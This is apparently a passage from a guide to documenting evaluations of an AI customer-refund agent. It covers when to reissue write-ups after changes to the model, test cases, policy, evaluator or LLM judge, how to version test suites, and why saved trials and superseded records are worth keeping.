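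This is a good argument against treating a completeness score as a quality score, but a weak one against disclosure. If the refund suite had contained only valid requests, readers could have seen the fault at a glance in a coverage table, but not from the pass rate alone. Zhu and colleagues could find the do-nothing fault in τ-bench because they had access to the tasks and the scoring code.

Organizations that require documentation can still make the problem worse. If a manager rejects every write-up that scores below 0.8, teams will learn to fill in fields just to reach that score. It is better to require the fields, ignore the total score, and have somebody who didn't work on the agent ask the 13 questions.

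### What to reissue after a change

Dhar and colleagues recommend a new card after each major model version or significant round of further training. An agent's write-up needs updates more often, because its behavior also depends on the scaffold, the tools and the documents it reads. How much of the work the team has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | What the team has to do again | What it reissues |
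|---|---|---|
| Model, settings, prompt, scaffold or tools | Run every trial, and label new explanations to measure the judge's errors on the new agent | Run record, judge record, results and verdict |
| New or corrected test cases | Check the expected outcomes, then run those cases on every version in the comparison | Coverage table, case records and results for both the old and new suites |
| Refund policy | Review every expected outcome, update the test environment and run every trial | Everything except the parts of the purpose and method that still apply |
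| Payment checker | Test it on known good and bad records, then rescore the saved trials | Evaluator version, results and a list of reversed verdicts |
| LLM judge or its prompt | Measure its errors against staff labels, then rescore the saved replies | Judge record, corrected pass rate and verdict on explanations |
| Threshold | Nothing, but the new threshold applies only to the next test | The reason, the date and the verdict under the old threshold |

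If a team keeps the transcripts and final states, it can usually apply a new evaluator without running the agent again. If it saved only the verdicts, it would have to rerun all 300 trials, and it couldn't tell whether a different score came from the evaluator or from chance.

Version numbers help readers see what kind of change took place. NAAIMES recommends three-part numbers, such as 1.0.0. The first part changes with a significant redesign, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. If the refund team added a case in which the payment system is down, the suite would become version 1.1.0. A new refund deadline that reversed the correct action in case 47 would justify version 2.0.0.

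The score can change a lot even when the evaluator's version number changes only slightly. A bug fix can reverse dozens of verdicts, as happened with τ²-bench. The team should therefore rescore the saved trials after every evaluator release and publish the list of verdicts that changed.

The team should also keep the old write-up and mark it as superseded, with a link to the new one. If a customer disputes a refusal from October, the shop needs the evaluation of the agent it was using in October, and a silently updated write-up would describe a different agent.
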